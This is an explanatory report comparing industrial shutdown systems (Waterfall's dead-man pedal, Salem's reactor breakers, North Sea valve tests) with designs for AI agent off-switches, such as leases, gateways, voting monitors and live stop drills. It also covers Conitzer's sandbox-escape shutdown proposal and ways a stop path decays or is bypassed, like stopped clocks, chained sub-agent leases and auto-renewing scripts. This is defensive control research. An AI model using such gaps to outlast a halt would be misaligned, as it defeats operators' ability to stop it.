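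According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, and either too much or too little pressure would trigger the emergency brake. On the pedals that investigators measured, the control took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. An unconscious driver's legs could supply enough force to keep it set. An instructor had reported the problem in 1988. In 1991 the manufacturer replied that it could happen only with a driver heavier than 115 kg, and the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kg.

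The pedal passed its tests, including one after the accident. The only documented check in the 90-day inspection was that an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on. This showed that the pedal could detect a foot, but didn't test whether it could detect that a driver had collapsed.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose by wedging the stick of a signal flag above it. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from using the controls, which may have been one reason some wedged the pedal.

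A vigilance control is harder to satisfy by accident than a pedal, because an unconscious driver can keep steady pressure on a pedal but can't respond to a new warning. If the driver does nothing for a set time, the control shows a light, then sounds a warning, then applies the brakes. A study for the inquiry concluded that a vigilance control of a type already fitted to other trains would have prevented the accident. The ministry's investigators cautioned that on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the control applied the brakes, so they did not consider it a full substitute for the pedal.

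### A second actuator of a different kind

After Salem, the NRC's remedy was to make the automatic signal also operate the shunt trip. The shunt trip needs power to act, so a broken wire could have disabled it without anyone noticing. NRC's *Reactor Trip Breaker Automatic Shunt Trip* (1984) describes a safeguard that keeps a small current flowing through the trip's coil, too weak to move the trip. If the circuit breaks, the current stops and a relay sets off an alarm and a yellow light in the control room. This reveals electrical faults, but presumably not a jammed coil.

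Tests at the San Onofre plant in California in March 1983 had already shown the benefit of using two different devices. Four breakers failed to open through their undervoltage coils, but the shunt coils worked in every test. According to the NRC, the reactors would still have shut down because San Onofre's automatic signal went to both coils.

NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992) reviewed breaker failures from 1986 to early 1991. It found several cases in which one of the two devices failed and only one in which both failed and the breaker stayed closed. The NRC concluded that the changes had made the breakers more reliable. But plants had also improved their maintenance and testing, and the review does not report how often breakers opened correctly, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the second device.

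A second actuator can complete a shutdown when the first fails, but it can also hide the failure, as the manual shutdown at Salem did. The NRC therefore required separate tests of the two actuators. When Salem's proposed rules for the monthly test did not make this clear, the NRC told the plant to change the wording. Both actuators also lift the same trip bar, so neither would work if the bar jammed.

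For an AI agent, a company could combine revoking the agent's credentials with blocking its network connection. The two methods differ enough that one bug is unlikely to break both, provided that an engineer does not need the same login to use them. (This is an inference from the reactor case.)

### Keeping the stop apart from normal control

US nuclear rules also limit the connections between a plant's protection system and its ordinary controls so that they do not significantly impair safety (NRC, *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide*, 2010). Separation protects against a single cause disabling both systems, and against changes to the controls that would also break the shutdown system.

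*The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, argues that industrial AI has often moved in the opposite direction. A traditional plant controller can close a valve without a central computer, so it still works when the network fails. Many newer systems run an AI model on site but keep the rules that constrain it in the cloud. If the connection drops, the model can keep running without those rules.

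NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that NVIDIA says the design can take just milliseconds to quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary.

A separate shutdown valve is idle, however, so its faults can stay hidden longer than those of a valve in daily use. Separation therefore works best alongside a design that reveals such faults.

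### Bypasses that expire or sound an alarm

US nuclear control rooms must show operators when someone has bypassed or deliberately disabled a redundant part of a safety system, according to the NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984). A rule introduced after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident calls for this indication to be automatic, so it doesn't depend on a technician remembering to record the change. But operators can stop noticing a light that stays on for months.

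A timer ends a bypass even if everyone forgets about it. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, says in a commentary on the process industry's safety standard that every bypass needs a time limit, with other precautions in place until it ends. Chevron's bypass standard exempts start-up and test overrides that automatically restore protection after a delay, which gives staff a practical reason to prefer timers. Chevron's other critical bypasses generally come under that standard or a management of change review.

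A timer fails if staff have another way to bypass the interlock, as they did at Rotterdam, or if they keep resetting it. A 12-hour bypass that each shift renews can last all year. Limiting the number of renewals, or requiring a more senior person to approve the third, would make this harder.

Keys can limit who installs a bypass and how many are in force. Kenexis recommends a key switch wired directly to the safety system. While the switch is in its normal position, the system ignores any bypass request from the operators' screen. If several switches share one key, and each holds the key for as long as its bypass is on, staff can bypass only one safeguard at a time. The next shift can also see from the empty hook on the wall that a bypass is in force. The arrangement fails when someone cuts a second key. The supervisors' open logins at Institute had much the same effect as spare keys, because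 others in the control room could use them to bypass safeguards.

### Leases for AI agents

Software can combine a fail-safe supply with a dead-man's control. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. They wanted computers to keep local copies of shared files without checking for changes at every use. If a computer holding a lease crashed, the file server only had to wait for the lease to expire.

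A company could control an AI agent's permission to act in the same way:

1. The agent holds no lasting passwords or keys. A separate program, the gateway, holds them and carries out the agent's requests.
2. The gateway acts on a request only while the agent has a valid lease.
3. An independent lease service regularly sends the gateway a new lease, provided that nobody has ordered a halt.
4. To halt the agent, an operator tells the service to stop renewing. If the service crashes, its own key expires or its connection breaks, the renewals also stop and the gateway blocks the agent.

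*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which an agent has no permissions by default and receives a temporary lease for each task. The lease ends when the task is complete, time or budget runs out, a regular signal fails to arrive, or someone orders a halt. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests permissions that last about five minutes. It explains that a permission the recipient can check offline is extremely hard to revoke, while one that must be checked with a central service slows every transaction. Short-lived permissions are a compromise because they soon expire without being revoked, and the agent has to contact the service only to renew them.

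Leases protect against several kinds of decay. A failed part stops the renewals, and a change that breaks the connection, such as an engineer renaming an account, may stop them too. An agent missing from the company's register gets no lease, so it stops without the company having to find it. This works only if the agent has no other credentials.

In the earlier release model, with quarterly tests and one release in 1,000 breaking the stop path, the path was dead 26% of the time. If a lease turned nine out of ten of those breaks into an immediate halt, only one release in 10,000 would cause a hidden break, and the path would be dead 3.2% of the time.

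The tenth break might be in the link between the operator's halt button and the lease service, in which case the service would keep renewing the lease after someone pressed the button. To cover this link, the operator's console could send the service a regular signal, and the service would renew the lease only while it received that signal. A signal from another part of the system would be weaker evidence that the link was working, just as pressure on the pedal at Waterfall did not prove that the driver was conscious.

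### How a 60-second lease runs out

Suppose each lease lasts 60 seconds and the service renews it every 20. If the service fails, the agent can keep acting for 40 to 60 seconds, depending on how recently the lease was renewed, with an average of 50. An agent that takes one action a second could take up to 60 more actions.

A deliberate halt through the lease service takes just as long, so the company also needs a command that blocks the gateway at once. If that command fails, the lease still limits the delay. With five-minute permissions, up to 300 actions could go through before the halt took effect, instead of 60.

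One missed renewal does no harm, because the next arrives with about 20 seconds to spare. After two misses, the third attempt is due at 60 seconds, exactly when the lease expires. In practice it will be late. Gray and Cheriton subtract the time a message takes to arrive and an allowance for clocks that disagree:

usable lease = full lease − message delay − clock allowance

If the message takes one second and the allowance is two, the gateway can use the lease until second 58. The third renewal arrives at second 61, so two missed renewals halt the agent for three seconds.

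This could happen often. If one renewal in a hundred fails at random, two in a row will fail about once every two days. Renewing every 18 seconds instead of 20 would let the third attempt arrive at second 55, in time to keep the lease alive. Three failures in a row would then be needed to halt the agent, and these would occur about once in seven months. (Real network faults tend to come in clusters, so the improvement would be smaller.)

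The lease also depends on the gateway's clock. Gray and Cheriton warn that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using an expired lease. If the gateway's clock stopped, the agent could run indefinitely, so the company should have a separate system check the clock.

Sub-agents can extend the delay. If an agent issues a 60-second lease to a sub-agent just before its own lease expires, the sub-agent can act for nearly a minute longer, and a third level adds another minute. Requiring each lease to expire no later than the one it came from prevents this.

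People can also defeat the design. An engineer tired of interruptions might issue a month-long lease or write a script that renews leases automatically. Either would bypass the check, just as the flag stick bypassed the dead-man control in the driver's cab.

### When a healthy system stops

The main objection to these designs is that a fault in the safeguard can stop a system that is working properly. If the renewals depend on a network connection that works 99.9% of the time, NSPE calculates that the connection can be down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. Unless the interruptions are brief enough for the lease to outlast, a working agent would be halted for most of that time. People under pressure to restore service may then weaken the safeguard.

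Google faced this pressure after an outage in June 2025, though no AI off-switch was involved. Its cloud service checks every request against rules and usage limits. A rule with blank fields crashed the checking program worldwide, and many legitimate requests failed. In its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google promised to redesign the program so that it "fails open", letting requests through if a check breaks. That is reasonable for a usage limit, but if a company applied the same fix to an agent's lease, a broken stop path would once again leave the agent running.

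Restarting can be difficult too. Amazon's cloud service uses leases to manage the physical servers that run customers' programs. In October 2025 a fault in another service prevented renewals for more than two and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says that when the fault ended, so many servers needed new leases at once that the attempts timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this and took another three hours to restore all the leases. Programs already running carried on, because a server without a lease only had to stop accepting new ones. If the leases had governed permission to run, as they would for an AI agent, all the programs could have stopped.

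An abrupt stop can cause harm, for example by leaving a database transfer half finished. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that ending an agent's work in a high-stakes setting can also cause serious economic loss.

### Voting, stages and a safe state

Engineers can reduce false stops by letting several devices vote. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless run and a 1% chance of missing a dangerous one. If the monitors make their mistakes independently, the results are:

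| Arrangement | Stops a harmless run | Misses a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 1% |
| Two, and either can stop the run | 2% | 0.01% |
| Two, and both must agree to stop it | 0.01% | 2% |
| Three, and any two can stop it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With only two monitors, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both about 33-fold, and a faulty monitor shows up because it keeps disagreeing with the other two. Failures with a common cause remove much of this benefit. If a tenth of misses affect all three monitors together, the chance of missing a dangerous run rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%.

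Voting can make leases more dependable too. Suppose three services each work 99.9% of the time and the agent may act while any two of them renew its lease. If they fail independently, the agent would be halted for only about 95 seconds a year. An operator's halt order would have to reach at least two services. If all three used the same network connection, the downtime would return to almost nine hours a year.

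Where stopping and restarting take a long time, a plant can wait briefly before acting to see whether the problem clears. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) recommends such delays for some refinery trips, supported by an analysis of process safety time, which checks that the trip can still make the plant safe before equipment fails. By the same reasoning, a 60-second lease is too long for an agent that could empty a bank account in ten seconds.

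The agent can use the time before its lease expires to stop in stages:

| Time since the last lease was issued | Response |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds, first renewal missed | The on-call engineer gets an alert, and the agent starts no new tasks |
| 40 seconds, second renewal missed | The agent completes or reverses short tasks it has already started |
| 58 seconds, lease no longer usable | The gateway blocks all further requests |

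The last stage must work without the agent's cooperation, though the first two can depend on it. Tasks that other services are already carrying out need separate instructions, and *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* proposes deciding beforehand whether each task should finish or be cancelled.

The final state also has to be safe in the circumstances. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped but did not detect that she was trapped underneath, and it dragged her more than 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane.

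A system that has entered a safe state must also stay in it until someone has checked that it can safely resume. At the Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Australia in 2023, driverless trucks lost contact with their central system. An excavator operator got out of his cab during the outage. As he was walking back, the connection returned and a truck started moving by itself, reversed and hit the excavator. Nobody was hurt. An ordinary lease would create the same danger, because the agent could resume as soon as its lease was renewed.

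The usual remedy is a latch that keeps the system stopped until a person resets it. Kenexis gives this as the general rule for industrial safety systems, but says that an automatic restart is sometimes less hazardous. It describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place. A company running AI agents might allow automatic restarts after a lapse of a few seconds, but require a person to approve a restart after a longer lapse, or after any lapse if the agent can move machinery.

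### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design in which an AI's own growing abilities trigger the shutdown. Developers would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. They would run it in a deliberately weak sandbox (a restricted computing environment) inside a much stronger one, with a shutdown button between the two. An AI too weak to reach the button would do its work, while one with dangerous abilities would break out of the inner sandbox and press it. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access could tell the AI about a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

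Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that developers will test an AI between those two levels before trying a stronger one, that this AI will press the button immediately, and that the developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

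He calls these assumptions strong, and the paper reports no experiments. An AI might waste time looking for a way out, although he thinks developers could design it to give up quickly. It might also find a way out only after years of useful service, when people could no longer manage without the AI.

The last part of the assumption depends on the developers rather than the AI. They would lose a useful system with each shutdown, and might respond by strengthening the inner sandbox a little and starting again. If they did this often enough, the AI could become dangerous before it could reach the button.

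## Tests, bypass records and audits, and the evidence that they work

Leases and fail-safe valves expose some faults without anyone looking for them. Other faults, such as a seized valve or a stop command that no longer reaches half the agents, have to be looked for. Plants do this by testing their shutdown systems, recording every bypass and having auditors check both the tests and the records. Shutdown systems maintained this way have performed well over many years, but it is harder to tell how much testing contributed, because plants have usually improved their equipment at the same time.

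### Testing from the sensor to the valve

Return to the vessel whose feed valve shuts when the pressure gets too high. If the vessel is out of use for the day, the valve can close completely, and a thorough proof test might go like this:

1. Before anyone cleans, greases or moves anything, a technician applies pressure at the sensor until the trip acts.
2. A colleague at the valve times how long it takes to close, then measures any leak through it.
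3. They write down the trip pressure, the closing time and the leak rate, and compare each with a limit set in advance.
4. If a result is outside its limit, they find the cause, repair it and repeat the whole test.
5. They reconnect the sensor and remove any temporary wiring. Someone who did not do this work then checks that the trip is back in service.

The order of testing and maintenance matters because working a stiff valve may free it. If the crew greases the valve before testing it, the valve may pass, and the record will show as healthy a valve that would have stuck the day before.

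Recording measured values is more useful than recording only a pass or a fail. Goff (2016) recommends it in *Learning from the Causes of Failures of Offshore Riser Emergency Shutdown Valves* so that operators can predict when a valve will fall below its standard. The most common standard he found for these valves was closing within 60 seconds. A valve that took 30, 41 and 52 seconds in three successive years would pass every time, but its closing time would be rising by 11 seconds a year, so it would probably fail the next year.

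Real tests are often less careful. HSE's *Pipeline Riser emergency shut down valves* reports missing records, tests that did not follow the written procedure, and leak tests done at pressures that were too low. Some leak results had no units, so nobody could compare them with a limit.

A plant that cannot test the whole chain at once tests it in parts. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) describes how this is done at US reactors built by the same manufacturer as Salem's. One test feeds an artificial signal into the electronics just after the sensor, and technicians calibrate the sensors separately every 18 months or at refuelling. A second test covers the logic but not the breaker coils. In a third, technicians use local pushbuttons to open each breaker with each of its two devices in turn, while a spare breaker takes its place. Staff also move each control rod a little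 every month, and at each refuelling they time how long the rods take to drop.

Judging from the test descriptions, two of these tests could both miss a fault at the point where they meet. North Sea operators seem to have had a similar problem. Taf Powell, then head of HSE's offshore division, reported that they tested complete loops too little, which made their safety equipment less reliable (Powell (2008), in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*).

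### Bypass registers and warning figures

A bypass register lists every safeguard that is out of action, and its entries have to be specific enough for someone on the next shift to act on. The examples below are invented:

| Entry | Refinery furnace | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Low-flow interlock | Automatic halt on the refund agent |
| Reason | Technicians are replacing the flow meter | The monitor wrongly halts long conversations |
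| Owner | Day-shift supervisor, by name | On-call engineer, by name |
| Protection meanwhile | An operator watches a second meter and can cut off the gas | A person approves every refund above $50 |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today | 24 hours from now |
| Check on removal | A second technician makes the interlock trip | A harmless test run triggers the halt |

The substitute protection is usually worse than the safeguard it replaces. Under HSE's usual assumption, an operator on watch is ten times as likely to fail as the valve with a perfect yearly test. The bypass therefore needs an expiry date even when an operator is on watch.

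Managers who cannot read every entry need summary figures, but the obvious ones can mislead. Suppose a site has 100 shutdown valves with the failure rate used earlier, 0.02 a year. It tests 98 of them every year but has not tested the other two for eight years. Its managers can report that 98% of tests are on time. But each neglected valve has a 15% chance of being dead, against an average of 1% for the others, so those two account for nearly a quarter of the expected dead valves. The managers would have learned more from the age of the oldest overdue test. Goff found riser valves that had gone three, four, seven and eight years without a test, longer than their operators' own stated intervals.

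Total hours on bypass have the same weakness. Fifty safeguards bypassed for a day each and one bypassed for fifty days both add up to 1,200 hours, but the second looks much more like a forgotten bypass.

### What the rules require

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. *Performance assessment of subsea safety systems subject to heterogeneous failure modes* explains that companies following the standard must show by calculation that each system is reliable enough. They must also keep that calculation valid during operation. The standard calls for written test procedures, tests that cover the sensor, the logic and the final element, and records of the results. If a company bypasses a safeguard while the process is running, it must protect the process another way.

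The US process safety rule, which covers plants with large quantities of listed dangerous chemicals, is broader and less exact. Employers must inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems, alarms and interlocks at intervals consistent with the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice, and more often if experience shows the need. Each record must give the date, the tester's name, the device, what the tester did and the result. Employers must correct a defect before using the equipment again, or take other precautions and correct it promptly. At least every three years, they must certify that they have audited their own compliance.

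The US rule sets no minimum for test coverage. A plant could keep perfect records of a test that misses 40% of faults, and an inspector would have to argue from good engineering practice that the test was too weak.

### Reactor trips in the years after Salem

Some of the best evidence comes from Eide and colleagues, who studied reactors with Westinghouse protection systems from 1984 to 1995 for the NRC. Operators or automatic systems shut these reactors down without warning 1,845 times while they were running, and the protection system as a whole never failed.

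Even with no failures in a record of this size, the true failure probability is uncertain. The researchers counted zero failures as half a failure, which gives a failure probability of about 0.00027 per demand, with an upper limit of about 0.001. Adding 3,262 tests lowers the estimate to about 0.0001. For a more precise estimate, they reviewed about 15,000 records and worked out how often each part failed. From those failure rates, they calculated that the whole system would fail about once in 45,000 demands without help from the operators.

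They also compared the breakers with estimates made around the time of the Salem failures:

| What fails | Estimate from 1983 or earlier | Estimate for 1984–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| One breaker, using only its undervoltage device | 0.004 | 0.00029 |
| Both breakers, without the automatic shunt trip | 0.0002 | – |
| Both breakers, with the automatic shunt trip | 0.00005 | 0.0000016 |

Eide and colleagues credit both better maintenance and the automatic shunt trip, the second device that the NRC required after Salem. The first row excludes the shunt trip, yet the failure probability still fell about 14-fold, so something else must have helped. Better maintenance and testing are likely reasons, as are the new undervoltage parts that plants introduced at about the same time.

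Part of the fall may also come from how failures were counted. The later figure includes no mechanical failures in 13,546 demands, but it leaves out five that crews found in tests while their plants were shut down. The estimate for both breakers failing is even less certain, because very few such failures have been recorded. At most, these figures support the conclusion that the breakers improved a great deal and that the second device was not the only reason.

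The rest of the protection system improved too. Independent failures of its components fell from 81 a year at their peak to 38 in 1995, and failures with a common cause fell from 23 in 1986 to five in 1994. Unplanned shutdowns became about 90% rarer. That is good for safety, but with so few real demands on their shutdown systems, plants increasingly had to learn about them from tests.

In 1986 the NRC allowed many plants to test their measuring channels every three months instead of every month. Eide and colleagues saw no significant harm from the change, since the channels contributed only 10 to 20% of the system's failure probability. But they did not know when each plant had switched, so they assumed quarterly tests throughout. Their conclusion therefore comes from a calculation rather than a comparison of plants before and after the change.

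### Valve tests in the North Sea

Norway has the longest public series of routine test results. Its offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects them every year from the companies that run the platforms. The table shows part of the latest set (Havtil, 2026). Each platform counts equally in the averages, however many tests it carried out.

| Device | Tests per platform, 2025 | Failed, 2025 | Long-run average | Industry norm |
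|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 452 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Gas detectors | 238 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Riser valves, closing | 12 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 50 | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 86 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% |
| Deluge valves | 27 | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% |

(A riser valve seals the pipe that carries oil or gas between the seabed and the platform. Blowdown valves let gas out of the equipment in an emergency, downhole valves shut the well below ground and deluge valves release water onto a fire. The averages run from 2005, or 2007 for riser valves.)

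Detectors fail their tests far less often than valves do, which fits HSE's warning that the moving parts are often the weakest part of a trip. A test that ends at the control panel is therefore not enough, because it can produce excellent results without checking the valves.

The three-year average rate at which riser valves failed to close fell until 2015, rose until 2021, fell to its lowest level in 2024 and rose again in 2025. It stayed above the industry's own norm of 1% throughout. Twenty years of regular testing and published results have therefore kept the failure rate low but have not steadily reduced it.

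There are too few tests to judge a single platform by one year's results. With 12 tests, one failure gives a failure rate of 8%. Even if every riser valve met the norm exactly, each platform would have an 11% chance of at least one failure in a year, and about eight of the 70 platforms would exceed the norm by chance, compared with the six that exceeded it in 2025.

A failure rate can also fall either because the valves have improved or because the tests are finding fewer faults. Tests may become less thorough if managers reward low failure rates. Havtil suggests that greater awareness and better testing may explain the improvement in several devices. That is plausible if better testing leads crews to repair valves properly, but a more thorough test would at first raise the failure rate by finding faults that the old one missed.

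The companies supply the data themselves, and *Risk Level Project in Norwegian Oil and Gas* (Vinnem, 2025) describes the submissions as partly voluntary. Havtil has some reason for caution, because in one category of overdue repairs (surfaces, fire protection and insulation) the companies reported lower figures than its own audits of some operators indicated. The total backlog of preventive maintenance also nearly doubled in 2025, although the most safety-critical part shrank slightly. If the larger backlog affects the valves, the test results may not show it for a year or more.

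British figures for riser valves are similar. Goff looked at failures reported to HSE over about seven years and estimated that 1.2% of tests had failed (68 of roughly 5,500). That is probably too low, because the operators who answered his survey covered only 117 of the 179 reported cases. If the missing cases followed the same pattern, the rate would be about 1.9%, close to the Norwegian average of 2.0% at the time. Few operators had reported failures before mid-2009, so the true figure would be higher still.

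About a third of the failures Goff studied were discovered when someone needed the valve. Tests found the other two-thirds, which he takes as a sign of how useful the tests are. They would have been more useful if operators had acted on the results. Nearly half the failed valves had failed before. Crews had put 29 of them, over a quarter, back into service after only working them back and forth or lubricating them. A valve freed this way passes its next test even though the cause of the sticking is still there.

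### What Britain's inspections changed

HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations between 2004 and 2007 in its Key Programme 3 (KP3) campaign. Teams of three inspectors rated each topic red, amber or green and also rated tests of individual devices, such as emergency shutdown valves (HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*). Nearly 60% of installations fell short on the plant's physical condition, according to Offshore Technology. Inspectors found maintenance backlogs of 26,000 hours (SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry*, 2009).

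Powell thought that operators could improve their maintenance considerably through better planning, better training and clear standards for each test, without spending much on new equipment. This was an experienced regulator's judgement, and KP3 did not measure the effect.

SHP reports that operators had dealt with every red rating from the KP3 campaign by July 2009. HSE's follow-up still found safety equipment whose performance couldn't be measured effectively because the standards for it were unsuitable (Energy Voice). Most of the valve failures in Goff's study were reported later, including failures of valves that crews had greased and returned to service. An inspector can confirm that an operator has fixed a particular valve, but changing how crews respond to the next stuck valve takes longer. There is also no comparison group to show how much KP3 contributed to any change.

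### Tests that cause faults

A test can leave a device in worse condition, as happened with the lever on Buncefield's high-level switch. The clearest statistics on this again come from the reactors.

In the Westinghouse system, two circuit cards, one for each half of the system, cut the current to the breakers' undervoltage devices. NRC staff knew of five card failures up to 1985, four of them caused by maintenance during shutdowns. In 1989 maintenance disabled both cards at one plant, but staff discovered this before restarting the reactor. In 1991 a plant restarted with a damaged card, and its staff found out only when they reviewed an unplanned shutdown that the other half of the system had carried out.

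Some plants then began testing the cards after this kind of maintenance, and some fitted new cards with a protective fuse. Eide and colleagues found no further card failures up to 1995. The two remedies overlapped, so it is impossible to tell which one worked. The researchers still calculated that a joint failure of the cards accounted for almost half the chance that the automatic system would fail. In most other risk studies, joint failures of the breakers had ranked first.

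Testing also takes time, and a plant that keeps running during a test may have no protection until it ends. Suppose each test of the valve in the earlier example disables it for two hours. Frequent tests catch faults sooner but add more of these gaps. If τ is the length of the test in years, the share of time that the valve is out of action is:

τ/T + λT/2

The valve is out of action least when T = √(2τ/λ), which here is about eight weeks. It is then unavailable 0.3% of the time. With a test every week the figure would be 1.2%, slightly worse than with a test every year. Spare equipment changes this result, which is one reason reactor crews put another breaker in place before they test the first. A software test that takes a second adds hardly any downtime.

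The crew may also forget to restore the valve. If this happens after one test in a hundred, and the next test reveals the mistake, the valve will be out of service for an extra 1% of the time however often the crew tests it. Monthly tests give twelve times as many chances to forget as yearly ones, but each mistake lasts a twelfth as long. Only a better check at the end of the test reduces this share. A second person who catches nine mistakes out of ten would cut it to 0.1%, but only by inspecting the valve and not just signing the form.

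Wear from testing is harder to quantify. An NRC study of ageing in reactor trip equipment listed testing as one cause of wear, but too few failures were reported per plant to be statistically significant.

### Audits that found nothing wrong

An audit should check whether the tests and registers work. On Piper Alpha, operators depended on permits to know which equipment was under repair. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that crews often departed from the permit procedure and that the company's own monitoring had not detected this. Senior managers assumed there were no problems because they had not heard of any.

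BP made a related mistake before the Texas City explosion. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined the company's five US refineries and concluded in 2007 that BP had treated falling injury rates as evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a relief system is large enough. The panel also found that BP's audits focused on whether sites met formal requirements and did too little to check how well their safety systems performed, and that BP did not always complete the repairs the audits called for.

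Powell reports that HSE found the same habit in the North Sea, where many companies' audits only checked that people were following procedures. *Major Hazard (Asset Integrity) Key Performance Indicators in use in the UK* (Lauder, 2012) calls KP3 a wake-up call for both companies and the regulator, because it revealed shortcomings that had gone undetected under a strict system of regulation. That system already included independent verifiers, who read test records and watched some of the tests.

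In spring 2026, Havtil found five breaches of the rules during a three-day audit of the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon gas field, the trade magazine Offshore reports. British operators now share their verifiers' findings with one another every quarter, along with figures for leaks and overdue safety-critical maintenance. This makes it harder for a company to treat a lack of reported problems as a good sign when other operators are all reporting some.

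A clean audit is often weak evidence because the sample is small. If 5% of a plant's interlocks are secretly on bypass and an auditor inspects ten at random, there is a 60% chance that all ten will be in order. An auditor who starts from the register can also check whether each listed bypass exists, but will not find unlisted ones. Starting at the equipment and comparing its condition with the register can reveal both unlisted bypasses and listed ones that are not actually in place.

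### The switches that worked

Accident reports make up much of the public literature on failed shutdown systems. They are a biased sample because nobody held an inquiry into the 1,845 reactor shutdowns that went as planned.

This can make good practices look useless. Suppose that out of 1,000 plants, 950 test their trips every year and 50 don't. Over ten years, ten of the plants that test and five of those that don't have a serious accident. Someone who reads the 15 accident reports will notice that two-thirds of the plants tested their trips, and may conclude that testing does little good. In fact about 1% of the plants that tested had an accident, against 10% of those that did not. (The figures are illustrative.)

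Even the right comparison might exaggerate the benefit of testing, because a company that tests its trips is probably careful in other ways. It may have newer valves and more experienced staff. Salem's breakers present the same problem, and counting more accidents would not solve it.

Accident investigations can create the opposite bias, because they often find overdue tests and poor maintenance that look like obvious warnings in hindsight. Poor maintenance makes an accident more likely, but it is too common to predict which platform will have one. KP3 found nearly 60% of the inspected installations in poor condition, and hardly any of them later had a disaster. Test results such as Norway's are valuable because they include the valves that closed as well as those that failed.

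### Drills for AI off-switches

*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware, 10 October 2026) reported, citing Axios, that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were working through scenarios in which a rogue AI attacks banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. It compared this planning to the Pentagon's war games.

These exercises, in which people talk through an emergency, are a good way to test the human part of the stop path. A company may discover that two executives each expect the other to give the order, or that nobody has a telephone number for the data centre at night. The managers on Claymore and Tartan could have benefited from such an exercise. But a discussion cannot reveal an expired key, because everyone taking part will assume that the stop command works.

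A live stop can. The company halts real agents doing real work, perhaps 1% of them at a quiet hour to begin with, and measures the time from the order to the last action. It should take that last action from somebody else's records, such as the bank's, because the agent's own status page may be wrong. It should also choose some of the agents that it would least like to interrupt, since those are the ones most likely to have exemptions. Afterwards a second engineer checks that the team has restored every alarm it silenced for the drill. (This and the other suggestions for AI drills are inferences from industrial practice.)

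Cloud companies already test their systems by breaking parts of them on purpose. Netflix became known for Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. An AI company could test its stop path the same way. It might let a key expire, cut the monitor's connection or lock the usual administrator's account, and see whether the agents stop or an alarm sounds. It could also feed the monitor a harmless imitation of an attack without telling the engineer on duty. This would test whether people notice the problem and decide what to do, as well as whether the stop command works.

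However, these exercises usually test whether a service keeps running when parts of it fail, which is the opposite of what a shutdown test checks. Netflix wants another server to take over when one dies, so that viewers notice nothing. Engineers who have spent years making a service survive the loss of any one part may have made it hard to stop. If a company switches off a whole data centre and its agents carry on from another, the reliability test has succeeded, but it has also shown the team responsible for the off-switch that cutting off one site is not enough.

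It is unclear whether any AI laboratory has published the results of a live shutdown test. The test of Anthropic's monitoring mentioned earlier, which used 40 simulated attacks, covered only detection. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 required one kind of switch to work in a real case, and it did, but one success is not enough to estimate a failure rate. Even 30 successful halts in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of failure was below about 10%. A useful publication would give the number of attempts and failures, as Norway's does, along with the share of agents covered, the time each halt took and the faults the tests found.

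AI companies could also settle the question that the reactor and valve records leave open, because they can run thousands of copies of the same control. A company could randomly assign half its low-risk agents to a daily test of the stop path and the other half to a monthly one. After six months, it would test them all on the same unannounced day and count the stop paths that failed. The equipment would be identical in both groups, so any difference beyond chance would come from how often it was tested. An oil company with a dozen riser valves, each with its own age and history, can't run this experiment.

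## What AI laws and company rules require for the upkeep of off-switches

Hardly any rule requires AI companies to test their off-switches. Lawmakers have focused on whether a switch exists and who may order its use. Chemical plants, in contrast, must by law test their shutdown systems and record the results.

The table compares the EU's AI law with two American proposals that are not in force. It shows whether each one requires the company to test the switch, record bypasses, keep the documentation current and review changes that could affect the switch. It also shows whether anyone outside the company checks its upkeep of the switch.

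| | EU AI Act (law) | AI Kill Switch Act (bill in Congress) | California's recommendations (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the switch | No express duty, but instructions must list necessary maintenance | No express duty | Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down |
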